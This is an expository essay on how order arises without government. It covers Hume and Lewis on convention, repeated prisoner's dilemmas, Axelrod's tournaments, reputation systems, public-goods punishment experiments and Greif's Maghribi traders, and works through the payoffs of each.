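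The possession rule fails one of Lewis's tests for a convention, because people who follow it don't want everyone else to follow it. A newcomer would much rather meet a holder who yields. Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf therefore drop the requirement that people want others to conform, which also lets Sugden count some forms of conditional cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as conventions. Vanderschraaf thinks the broader definition is closer to Hume's. However, it includes conventions that rely on the threat of force. Newcomers yield because they expect holders to fight, so the rule depends on people's willingness to defend what they have, even though it needs no central enforcer.

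### When people make mistakes

A population with two possible conventions may follow one for a long time and then switch to the other. Some game theorists study this by assuming that people usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a model by H. Peyton Young, who built on work by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob.

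The assurance game shows what can happen. With its original payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the others show it. Put ten people in a group. In each round everyone looks at what the group did last time and chooses the better reply, but each person has a 10 per cent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Three mistakes in the same round end a peace, because only seven in ten members have then shown restraint and everyone's best reply is to attack. The chance of three or more mistakes is about 7 per cent, so peace lasts 14 rounds on average. Ending a war takes eight mistakes in the same round, and the chance of that is less than one in 2.6 million.

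The group therefore spends nearly all its time at war, although everyone would prefer peace. Game theorists call joint attack the risk-dominant equilibrium because attacking is the better choice against someone who is equally likely to attack or not. Two 1993 papers, one by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and the other by Young, showed that as mistakes become rarer, a population in a game like this spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

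The better equilibrium can prevail when war is bad enough to make peace the safer choice as well. If joint attack gives each party only ½ instead of 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint is the better choice whenever more than a third of the group shows it. It then takes seven mistakes to end peace but only four to end war.

These results describe the very long run, which may never arrive. In a group of 100 people with the original payoffs and the same rate of mistakes, peace would last about 240,000 rounds on average. It can collapse much sooner if people respond only to those around them. For example, the 100 might sit in a circle, each watching the two people next to him. If two neighbours attack by mistake in the same round, they and the people on either side of them all have an attacker beside them, so all four attack in the next round, and the attack spreads around the circle.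 A cluster of peaceful people can't spread in the same way, because those at its edges have an attacker on one side and will attack too.

### Do people need common knowledge?

Ken Binmore, an English game theorist, thinks Lewis demands too much by requiring common knowledge. People acquire common knowledge from public events that they see one another observe. The barbecue guests could all hear the cook, but a country's drivers have never gathered to watch one another learn to keep left. Binmore argues that if conventions needed common knowledge, large societies would have hardly any.

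One reply is that Lewis meant something weaker by "common knowledge" than the term suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required people only to have reasons to believe each step in the series, not to hold infinitely many actual beliefs. People have those reasons if some fact is open to everyone and they know that they draw similar conclusions from it, even if they never work through the steps. Lewis later called the term "unfortunate", because what he had described needn't be knowledge or even true. In *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argue that later game theorists overlooked distinctive features of his account when they defined common knowledge.

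This answers part of Binmore's objection. A driver who has seen thousands of cars keep left has reason to think that other drivers have seen the same. But the simplest calculation suggests that she doesn't need to consider what other drivers have seen or believe. In the driving game, keeping left is the better choice whenever the other driver is more likely than not to keep left, and she can estimate that chance by counting cars. Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, makes a related point with the example of an isolated people who believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is surely conventional, even though they don't know that they could have spoken differently.

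So common knowledge probably isn't necessary to maintain a convention. It matters more when people want to change one. Drivers who would all prefer the other side of the road can't switch by each privately deciding that it is better. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, the government announced a single time for the change, and each driver could expect the others to have heard.

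### Obligation and unfairness

Gilbert's main objection is that Lewis describes what people do but leaves out what they think they owe one another. If a group has a convention about how close to stand in conversation, its members usually feel that a person who stands too close is doing something wrong, and none of the five conditions includes this sense of wrongdoing.

Lewis foresaw the complaint and argued that conventions tend to become norms. Someone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences and his own, and others will tend to reproach or distrust him. Gilbert answers that a tendency isn't enough, since people could satisfy Lewis's definition without ever blaming anybody. In her account, members of a group jointly accept a rule and are therefore answerable to one another for keeping it. People traveling together are responsible for waiting if one of them falls behind, but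 strangers who share a seat on a train are not. Gilbert later granted that Lewis's analysis might fit some practices and hers others.

Amadae has the wider worry that Lewis reduces obligation to getting what one prefers. People who reason only in that way will break a rule whenever they gain by it. This is a serious problem for property, though it hardly matters on the road, where breaking the rule means a collision. Hume seems to have seen the problem, because he separates two motives. Self-interest leads people to establish the rules, and sympathy with those harmed by theft leads them to call it wrong. He thought that sympathy was too weak to control our passions, but that education and concern for reputation strengthened this disapproval.

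A convention can also be stable but unfair. Suppose two friends want to eat together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 2 from meeting at their own favourite, 1 from meeting at the other restaurant, and 0 from eating alone. If they always go to Luigi's, the friend who prefers Fabio's gets 1 every time, but would get 0 by going to Fabio's alone. They could toss a coin before each dinner and average 1½ each, but neither can start doing this without the other.

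The possession rule can be harsher. Someone who is the holder in a fraction *q* of contests averages 2*q*. If *q* is below one quarter, he does worse than the ½ he would average in the population where half the people fight. A person who never holds anything gets 0 in every contest and still can't improve his position, because he would lose 1 by fighting a determined holder.

Hume replies that "every individual person must find himself a gainer" from the scheme as a whole, since without it society would dissolve. That is true if the alternative is constant fighting, where everybody gets −1, but it doesn't show that the poor should prefer this property rule to a fairer one. People who do badly under a rule can accept the theory of convention's explanation of why it lasts and still demand a different one.

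### Why Hume still wanted government

Hume thought a large society needs more than conventions to maintain order. When a society grows into a tribe or nation, he writes, people see less easily that each breach of the rules leads to disorder, and they give in to smaller but more immediate gains. Later in the *Treatise* he contrasts two neighbours who drain a meadow they own in common with a thousand people who try to do the same. Each neighbour knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his share, but in a group of a thousand, everyone looks for an excuse to leave the work to others. Hume thought governments could build bridges and harbours and raise armies because they overcome this problem.

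Hume believed that small societies could manage without rulers. Barry (2010), in *David Hume as a Social Theorist*, quotes his claim that American tribes obeyed a captain only in wartime. Hume supposed that in peacetime they respected each other's possessions, exchanged them by consent and kept their promises without any authority to compel them.

Barry wrote in reply to Russell Hardin, who read Hume as holding that order in large societies depends on conventions of coordination. Barry argues that Hume's rules of justice solve a prisoner's dilemma, and that only a state can solve one with a large number of people. On his reading, Hume owes this argument to Hobbes. The two also disagree about how government began. Hardin thinks that it grew up slowly by convention. Barry points to a passage where Hume says that people who saw the need for government would assemble, choose magistrates and promise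 to obey them, which is very close to Hobbes's covenant. (Hume didn't think that the duty to obey still rested on such promises.)

The meadow example suggests why Hume's text can support both readings. Suppose that working lowers each neighbour's payoff by 1, that draining the meadow raises it by 3, and that the project fails unless both work. A man who works then gets 2 if his neighbour also works and −1 if his neighbour doesn't, while a man who stays at home gets 0. This is an assurance game, and each man will work if he is confident enough that the other will.

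Now suppose a thousand owners each give up 1 to do work that adds 3 to the total benefit, which they share equally. If everyone works, each still ends up with 2. But an owner who stays at home saves 1 and loses only 0.003, his share of the benefit from his own work. He does better by staying at home whatever the others do, so the larger group faces a prisoner's dilemma.

Barry seems to have the better case for large societies. A thief in a nation of millions does almost no damage to the institution of property, and no focal point or precedent gives him a reason to stop. Hume describes a "sensible knave" who generally keeps the rules but breaks them when he can profit safely. Hardin's reading fits two neighbours better, and it may also fit government, if subjects obey a ruler because they expect others to. But a society without a ruler needs some other way to deter theft.

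## When does repeated dealing make it pay to cooperate?

Hume's two farmers will need help with the harvest next year too, but the prisoner's dilemma table describes only a single exchange. Game theorists account for later exchanges by having the same two parties play repeatedly, then work out when the fear of losing future cooperation outweighs the gain from defecting now.

### How much the future has to matter

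A party's discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod gives two reasons why it is below 1. People care less about later payoffs, and two parties may never meet again, because one of them moves away, dies or goes bankrupt. If a farmer cares about next year as much as this one but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his neighbour will leave before then, his discount factor is 0.9. Getting 3 every year is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, or 30. In general, a payoff of *x* in every round is worth *x*/(1 − δ).

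Suppose that each farmer follows a policy of permanent retaliation. He helps until the other man fails to help, and after that he never helps again. A farmer who faces this policy gets 3 in every round if he keeps cooperating. If he defects he gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. So cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, and when δ is 0.5, the discounted later losses total exactly 2. The threat is also believable, because once both farmers have stopped helping, neither can gain by helping again alone.

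Tit for tat is a milder policy than permanent retaliation. A party using it cooperates in the first round and then does whatever the other party did in the round before. Someone who always defects gets the same payoffs against either policy, 5 once and 1 in every later round. But against tit for tat he can also defect, cooperate for one round while he is punished, and then defect again, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Alternating like this is worth 5/(1 − δ²), and cooperating throughout, which is worth 3/(1 − δ), is at least as good only if δ is at least two thirds.

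At a discount factor of 0.6, for example, steady cooperation with a tit for tat player is worth 7.5, constant defection is worth 6.5, and alternating between defection and cooperation is worth about 7.8. The threat of permanent retaliation would therefore deter a player from defecting, but tit for tat would not. Axelrod proves that when the discount factor is above two thirds, no strategy does better against tit for tat than steady cooperation.

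All of this depends on the parties not knowing which round will be the last. If they know it, each expects defection in that round and reasons backwards to defection in every earlier one, as in the repeated versions of Hobbes's state of nature. A relationship that has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round lasts ten rounds on average, and it can support cooperation, because in the tenth round the parties still expect nine more. A relationship of exactly ten rounds can't. (This requires each party to be sure that the other will reason all the way back. If each thinks that the other may simply be somebody who returns favours, it can pay both to cooperate until near the end.)

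Cooperation can break down even when the end of a relationship is not certain. In a description Axelrod quotes, when a manufacturer begins to fail, even its best customers stop paying and claim that the goods were late or faulty. They no longer expect to need the manufacturer, so their discount factor for that relationship has dropped.

### Too many equilibria

Patient parties can sustain many patterns of play besides cooperation. According to the folk theorem of game theory, almost any pattern can be an equilibrium if the parties are patient enough, can see what each other does, and each get more on average than they could guarantee themselves. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a party can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting, so sufficiently patient parties can sustain any achievable pattern that gives each of them more than 1 on average.

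Some of these patterns are unfair. Suppose one farmer helps every year, the other helps only every second year, and both will stop for good if either breaks the pattern. The first farmer averages a payoff of 1.5 a year and the second averages 4. If the discount factor is above about 0.84, neither gains by breaking the arrangement. The exploited farmer would much prefer equal treatment, but 1.5 is still better for him than the 1 he would get if all help ended.

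Rutten (1997), in *Anarchy, Order, and the Law*, warns that repeated dealing can sustain morally bad norms as well as good ones. Axelrod notes that firms which collude to keep prices high are also cooperating, at their customers' expense. And since defecting in every round is always an equilibrium, the theorem shows that order is possible but doesn't predict whether people will reach it.

### Taylor against Hobbes

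In *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976) and *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), the British political theorist Michael Taylor interpreted Hobbes's case for the state as the claim that people in a prisoner's dilemma will not provide peace and other shared goods for themselves. Taylor accepted that people face this dilemma but argued that they can still cooperate without a state, because people who live together face the same choice repeatedly and each can cooperate on condition that enough others do. He also argued that the state weakens the communities that make such cooperation possible, and so partly creates the need for itself.

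Taylor's argument covers groups as well as pairs, but Hume's meadow shows how one accidental absence could end cooperation in a large group. (The calculation is illustrative and isn't Taylor's.) When all thousand owners work, each gets 2 a year. Suppose that everyone stops for good after any year in which somebody stays at home. An owner who stays at home then gets 2.997 once and 0 ever after, so working is the better choice if his discount factor is above about one third, a lower threshold than the two farmers needed. But if each owner has a one in a thousand chance of missing a given year, perhaps through illness, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent, and the project would probably not survive its first year. Taylor thought that conditional cooperation was harder to keep up in large groups, where people can't easily watch one another.

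Axelrod states that in his version of the game, nobody can eliminate the other player or run away. In Hobbes's state of nature people can do both, and someone who has been killed can't retaliate. Taylor's reply to Hobbes therefore works well against the claim that nobody would keep a bargain to share labour, but much less well against the fear of a surprise attack.

Even so, people have sometimes restrained themselves when the other side was armed and hostile. On the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers in quiet sectors often avoided harming each other much between the big battles, if the men opposite did the same. A British officer who took over a sector from the French learned that they "fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first". This restraint lasted even though the generals on both sides wanted constant attrition. Axelrod attributes it to the same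 small units facing each other for long periods. It probably also helped that killing a few of the men opposite didn't stop the rest from firing back.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Since no strategy is best against every opponent, Axelrod tried to find out which strategies do well against a mixture of them. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0), and fourteen people did. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Axelrod ran the tournament five times.

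Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted, was the shortest program and won with an average of 504 points a game. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 each. Tit for tat never finishes a game ahead of its opponent, and it won because it drew out cooperation in game after game. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first, at least until the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401.

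One game shows what went wrong for the other programs. A program called JOSS played tit for tat but also defected without provocation about one time in ten. After it did this in the sixth round against tit for tat, the two programs began to punish each other in alternate rounds. After JOSS did it again in round 25, both defected in every remaining round. The final score was 241 to 236, and each program earned less than half of what it could have.

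Axelrod published his analysis and held a second tournament, with 62 entries from six countries. Each round now had a small chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the end. Tit for tat won again. An even more forgiving program, which defected only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th because other entrants had written programs designed to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these, TESTER, opened with a defection and, if its opponent did not retaliate, went on defecting every other round. TESTER finished 46th because many opponents did retaliate.

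The tournaments suggest how cooperation might last once it exists, but people in Hobbes's state of nature would have to start it. A lone cooperator among constant defectors does worse than they do. At a discount factor of 0.9, a tit for tat player gets 9 points against a defector, while two defectors get 10 each and two tit for tat players get 30 each. Axelrod calculates that a small cluster of tit for tat players would do better than the surrounding defectors even if only 5 per cent of the cluster's dealings were between its members. A family or a few friends could manage that, which fits Hume's view that people first learned to respect property at home.

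### Mistakes, forgiveness and extortion

Later work has made tit for tat look less special. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) got the surviving programs running again and reproduced tit for tat's victory. It also found that the original field suited the strategy unusually well, and that tit for tat is hard to displace from first place as long as the original entries make up most of the field.

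Tit for tat's main weakness is that it handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit for tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns punishing each other until another accident happens. When accidents are rare but keep happening, the players spend equal time in each of the four outcomes in the long run and average 2.25, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Two players who retaliate permanently do even worse, because after the first accident they get 1 forever.

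Players can recover by forgiving some defections at random, though forgiving too often lets opponents exploit them. If a player forgives a defection with probability *q*, an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 in one round and an average of 3*q* in the next. A very patient opponent is better off cooperating throughout only if (5 + 3*q*)/2 is at most 3, so *q* can't exceed one third.

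Another remedy is for a player to repeat their last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and change it after a payoff of 0 or 1. Two players who do this recover from an accidental defection in two rounds. The victim switches to defection, both then get 1, and both switch back to cooperation. However, a constant defector gets 5 from such a player every second round and 1 in the others, which averages 3, as much as mutual cooperation would give.

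In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player can fix the relation between the two sides' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. In one of their examples, the extortioner's average score always exceeds 1 by three times as much as the victim's does. The extortioner cooperates often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the victim but defects often enough to take most of the gain. The victim maximizes his own score by cooperating every time, which gives him about 1.9 and the extortioner about 3.7.

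It is less clear that extortion would spread, because two extortioners who meet end up defecting against each other for good. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed in 2013 that in large evolving populations, generous strategies tend to replace extortionate ones. Extortion is a greater threat where one party can commit to a policy and the other has to adapt, as might happen between a large firm and a small supplier.

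### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to the prospect of future dealings as these calculations require. Participants play a prisoner's dilemma for money with the same partner, and after every round the game has a fixed chance of continuing. When it ends, they start again with someone else. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices.

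People cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue, and this effect grows with experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of continuing from about 10 to about 90 per cent adds only 14 percentage points to first-round cooperation in people's first game. By their fifteenth game, the same change raises it from 20 to 81 per cent. Comparisons with games that have a known ending mostly match the theory's predictions. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) found more cooperation in open-ended games than in games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. A later experiment, in which people contributed to a shared fund, found no such difference, although contributions fell more steeply towards a known end.

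The thresholds are less reliable as predictions of what people do. In people's seventh game, 14 per cent cooperated in the first round when the discount factor was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. When it was high enough, 49 per cent cooperated, so about half still defected.

The reason seems to be that repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. Take two farmers with a discount factor of 0.9, each of whom either follows permanent retaliation or always defects. If both are retaliators, each gets 30, and if both are defectors, each gets 10. When they differ, the retaliator gets 9 and the defector 14. So each needs some assurance about the other, and how much he needs depends on the discount factor:

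| Discount factor | Chance of facing a retaliator above which cooperating is the better bet |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At exactly 0.5, a farmer should cooperate only if he is certain his neighbour will. Above 0.6, an even chance that the neighbour will cooperate is enough, so cooperation is risk-dominant. Risk dominance isn't always enough to produce high rates of cooperation, however. Dal Bó and Fréchette find such rates only when the required chance is well below one half. In one experiment with a discount factor of 0.875, about a third of people cooperated although cooperation was an equilibrium. In another with the same discount factor but a much smaller loss from trusting a defector, 86 per cent did.

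People also seem to form their expectations from experience. Someone whose last partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, which was usually with a different person. Most participants followed one of three simple strategies: constant defection, permanent retaliation or tit for tat.

These results support Taylor more than Hobbes, but only up to a point. Strangers in a laboratory can learn to cooperate almost all the time without a sovereign if conditions are very favourable, but many don't when conditions are merely adequate. They also risk no more than a few dollars by trusting the wrong person.

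### When people seldom meet twice

In a large town or market, a victim may never meet the cheat again and so have no chance to punish him. In 1992 Michihiro Kandori asked whether the other people the cheat would meet could deter him, even if nobody knew anybody's name or history.

In his model, everyone is paired at random with a new partner in each round and sees only what that partner does. Everyone cooperates at first. Anyone who meets a defector, or has defected himself, defects against everyone from then on. Game theorists call this the contagion strategy.

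Suppose that one of a thousand traders cheats. Her partner becomes a defector, so two people defect in the next round, and if both meet cooperators, four defect in the round after that. The number can double each round until nobody cooperates. The first cheater then gets 1 in every round instead of 3, so she won't cheat if she is patient enough. Her victims don't need to know who she is to punish her, because they defect against everyone.

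But the punishment arrives slowly. Even if the number of defectors doubles every round, the first defector still has at least an 87 per cent chance in the eighth round of meeting a cooperator from whom she can take 5. So she has to be more patient than the two farmers for cooperation to be worthwhile, and the required patience rises with the size of the group. Her victim also has to be willing to pass the defection on. He might prefer to keep cooperating, to avoid hastening the collapse that will hurt him too. Kandori dealt with this by assuming that the victim loses enough by cooperating with a defector that he stops cooperating.

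An accident has the same effect as a deliberate theft. If each of the thousand traders defects by mistake once in 10,000 dealings, the first mistake will come after ten rounds on average. It turns one more person into a defector, then several more, and since nobody ever goes back to cooperating, trade ends for good. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that a group can restore cooperation if everyone sees the same public signal and uses it to decide when to forgive. Sweden's drivers needed a common date to change sides for a similar reason.

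*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of such models, emphasises that how much people can cooperate depends on who meets whom, what they know about each other and how they can reward or punish. In the contagion model, people know almost nothing about each other, so they can't punish cheats without also punishing the innocent. They could do much better if they knew who had cheated.

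### Knowing a stranger's record

Indirect reciprocity means helping those known to have helped others. It relies on a partner's reputation instead of the memory of one's own dealings with them. Rutten describes this as a move from punishing anyone who cheats me to punishing anyone who cheats me or my friends.

In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how likely people must be to know a stranger's record for helping to be worthwhile. Suppose that the giver loses *c* by helping and the receiver gains *b*, that people learn a stranger's record with probability *q*, and that they help unless they know of a past refusal. Over one occasion to give and one to receive, a person who helps others ends up with *b* − *c*. A person who always refuses loses nothing and gets *b* whenever the giver doesn't know his record, an average of *b*(1 − *q*). Helping is therefore better if *q* is greater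 than *c*/*b*.

If a helper loses 1 and the person helped gains 3, helping is the better choice only when people know a stranger's record more than one time in three. A helper ends up with 2. A refuser averages 1.5 when people know half of all records, which is worse than helping, and 2.25 when they know only a quarter, which is better. The condition resembles the one for permanent retaliation, except that *q* is the chance that people know a stranger's record rather than the chance that they meet again. It assumes that a record stays attached to the person who earned it, which fails if a cheat can easily take a new name.

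Members of a large group also need to know everyone's history, whereas people who deal only with each other need to remember just one. Rutten points out that the resources needed to collect and share this information could use up what the group gains from cooperating.

The simplest kind of record, which Nowak and Sigmund called image scoring, also has a flaw. It counts any refusal against a person, even a refusal to help a known cheat. Suppose that Ann meets Carl, who has never helped anybody, and that half of all strangers will know what she does. Refusing saves her 1 but damages her record, so she loses 1.5 on average the next time she needs help. She therefore does better by helping him. Whenever *q* exceeds *c*/*b*, helping cheats is worthwhile for the same reason as helping honest people. If she refuses anyway, others will refuse her, their own records will suffer in turn, and the whole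 group may stop helping.

A better record takes account of whom Ann refused. Game theorists call her refusal justified if Carl was in bad standing, and they have identified eight rules of this general kind, the "leading eight", that can sustain cooperation. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), two of them represent the lenient and strict ends of the range. They judge Ann as follows, with image scoring for comparison:

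| What Ann does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses someone in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps someone in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses someone in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

Under simple standing, Ann keeps her good reputation whether or not she helps Carl, so she refuses and saves 1. Under stern judging, she has a further reason to refuse, because helping Carl would damage her record.

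Both rules need people to agree about who is in good standing. Suppose Ann refuses to help Carl because she knows he is a cheat. If Dina thinks Carl is honest, she will see the refusal as unjustified and think badly of Ann. If Dina then refuses to help Ann, those who know Carl better will think badly of Dina. Christian Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that most of the leading eight are no longer stable when people form private opinions and sometimes misperceive what others do.

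A group's members can keep their opinions of one another consistent by having someone announce who has cheated. Judges at medieval trade fairs did this, and like Hadfield and Weingast's council of elders, they left merchants to act on the rulings. In models of indirect reciprocity, acting on a ruling is easy because people who refuse to help a cheat also keep what they would have given up by helping. But a merchant who refuses a profitable trade to punish someone for cheating a stranger loses the profit.

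## Who punishes when nobody is in charge?

A merchant who refuses to trade with a cheat helps every honest trader, but is the only one to lose the sale. This is an example of peer punishment, which means accepting a loss in order to impose one on a group member who broke a rule. Everyone in the group is safer if cheats expect punishment, but each member would prefer that someone else do the punishing. Benefiting from punishment while leaving it to others is called second-order free-riding. If everyone does this, nobody punishes cheats, and they soon learn not to expect it.

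Hobbes's sovereign avoids this problem by making punishment somebody's job. A group without a sovereign needs either members who will punish even when it leaves them worse off or some arrangement that keeps the punisher's losses small. Economists have looked for such people in laboratory experiments. Most of the historical cases depend on an arrangement of this kind.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each student got 20 tokens a round and could keep them or put some or all into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens. If one student kept everything while the other three contributed everything, that student got 44 and the others got 24 each.

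In half the rounds, the students then saw what each member had contributed and could assign one another punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

Suppose Ann pays 9 tokens to give Carl five punishment points, and he responds by contributing all 20 of his tokens in the next round. Ann gets back 8 tokens from his contribution, so she has still lost 1 token. The other two members get 8 each and have paid nothing. Even if Carl keeps contributing long enough for Ann to profit, she would have done better to let one of the others punish him.

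Fehr and Gächter also removed the usual selfish reasons for punishing. Everyone was anonymous, the on-screen order of contributions changed every round so that nobody could build a reputation, and all the students knew which round was the last. In some sessions the groups stayed the same for ten rounds. In others the computer reshuffled 24 people into new groups every round, so a punisher could expect almost no benefit from the target's later behaviour. Selfish players would never punish under these conditions, and since they would expect no punishment, they would contribute nothing.

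| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The students did punish, and more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the average of the rest of the group. In the fixed groups, somebody who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points. At that rate, a student who kept everything while the others gave everything would lose about 30 of his 44 tokens, leaving him with 14, less than half of what he would have got by contributing. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which makes the threat believable because angry people don't stop to ask whether punishing will benefit them.

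The reshuffled groups never settled on a standard contribution, though. In their last round with punishment, the most common contribution was 15 tokens, and only 14 per cent of the students chose it. In the fixed groups, 82.5 per cent gave all 20 tokens. People who keep meeting seem to learn what the others consider a fair share. Strangers can also punish one another, but they have less chance to learn what the punishment is for.

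The experiment also made punishing easy, because participants knew exactly what everybody had contributed and nobody found out who had punished whom. In an experiment published in 2008, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let people retaliate against those who had punished them. Participants became less willing to punish, and contributions fell.

### When people punish the cooperators

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each group kept the same members throughout, and students could now pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. Students in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had. In some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment.

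| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The chance to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no reliable difference in the other five. Contributions were lowest where students punished cooperators most, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the cities. One would expect this if people respond to incentives, because someone who will lose tokens whether or not he contributes has no reason to start contributing.

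Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of cooperators. The students didn't know who had punished them, but a low contributor could guess it was a high contributor. Taking all the cities together, people spent more on punishing cooperators after a round in which they had been punished. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people enjoy getting ahead of others, and that some resent generous people for making them look bad.

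People are willing to punish at a loss, but this doesn't always support cooperation. Participants in Boston and Athens played under the same rules and paid the same price to punish, yet punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston and did not raise them in Athens.

### Punishing those who don't punish

In 1986 Axelrod proposed that a group could keep its members punishing defectors by also punishing anyone who failed to do so. He called this rule a metanorm and tested it in a simulation with 20 agents. Each agent has a level of boldness, which is how much risk of being seen it will accept when it defects, and a level of vengefulness, which is the chance that it will punish a defection it sees. A defector gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. When an agent punishes a defector, the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After every four rounds, the agents with the highest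 scores leave more copies of themselves.

When agents can punish only defectors, vengeful agents lose points by punishing, while the others benefit from the deterrent without punishing anyone. Vengefulness therefore dies out and boldness spreads. Axelrod then added a metanorm, which let agents also punish anyone who saw a defection and ignored it. As before, the punisher loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. An agent that spares a defector now saves 2 points but may lose 9 to each agent that notices. With the metanorm, the norm against defecting held in all five of Axelrod's runs.

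Each of those runs lasted only 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm had nearly always taken hold, as Axelrod reported, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When the norm is working well, timid agents defect only when hardly anyone will see, and an agent that lets such a defection pass is just as unlikely to be noticed. Agents can then become less vengeful without being worse off, until defecting is safe again. Oddly, the norm became more secure when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, because more frequent defections gave the agents more chances to catch those who didn't punish.

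The metanorm also depended on very large penalties. In a single round an agent could gain 3 by defecting but lose up to 3,078 by failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the losses from breaking the metanorm and from enforcing it to a tenth of Axelrod's figures, the norm collapsed quickly. They think the smaller figures are more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at the colleagues who said nothing to him.

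Punishing agents who let defectors off also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each agent would rather leave it to others. Axelrod's model avoids this further free-riding only by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment. If the levels could differ, an agent that punished defectors but not those who let them off would have a higher payoff and face no penalty.

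### Merchants who would not hire a cheat

The economic historian Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean whose letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant would ship goods to an agent in another port, who sold them and could easily lie about the price. According to Greif, the merchants employed agents only from their own community, wrote to one another about agents who cheated, and all refused to employ anyone who had cheated one of them. Around 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

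Greif argues that even a merchant in Sicily who had lost nothing had his own reason not to hire a known cheat, because any merchant would have to pay a cheat more to keep him honest. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can steal 10 on any voyage, that his discount factor is 0.9, and that any job has an even chance of ending after each voyage for reasons unrelated to his conduct. An agent with a clean record can always find another merchant, but if he steals he will never work again, so a wage of about 1.1 a voyage is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat has only his present job to lose, and it will probably end soon, so a merchant would have to pay him about 12.2 a voyage.

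So the Sicilian refuses him for selfish reasons. Each merchant's refusal also makes the cheat more expensive for the others to hire, because he has less to lose by cheating again. The merchants don't need to be angry or to punish those who hire him anyway.

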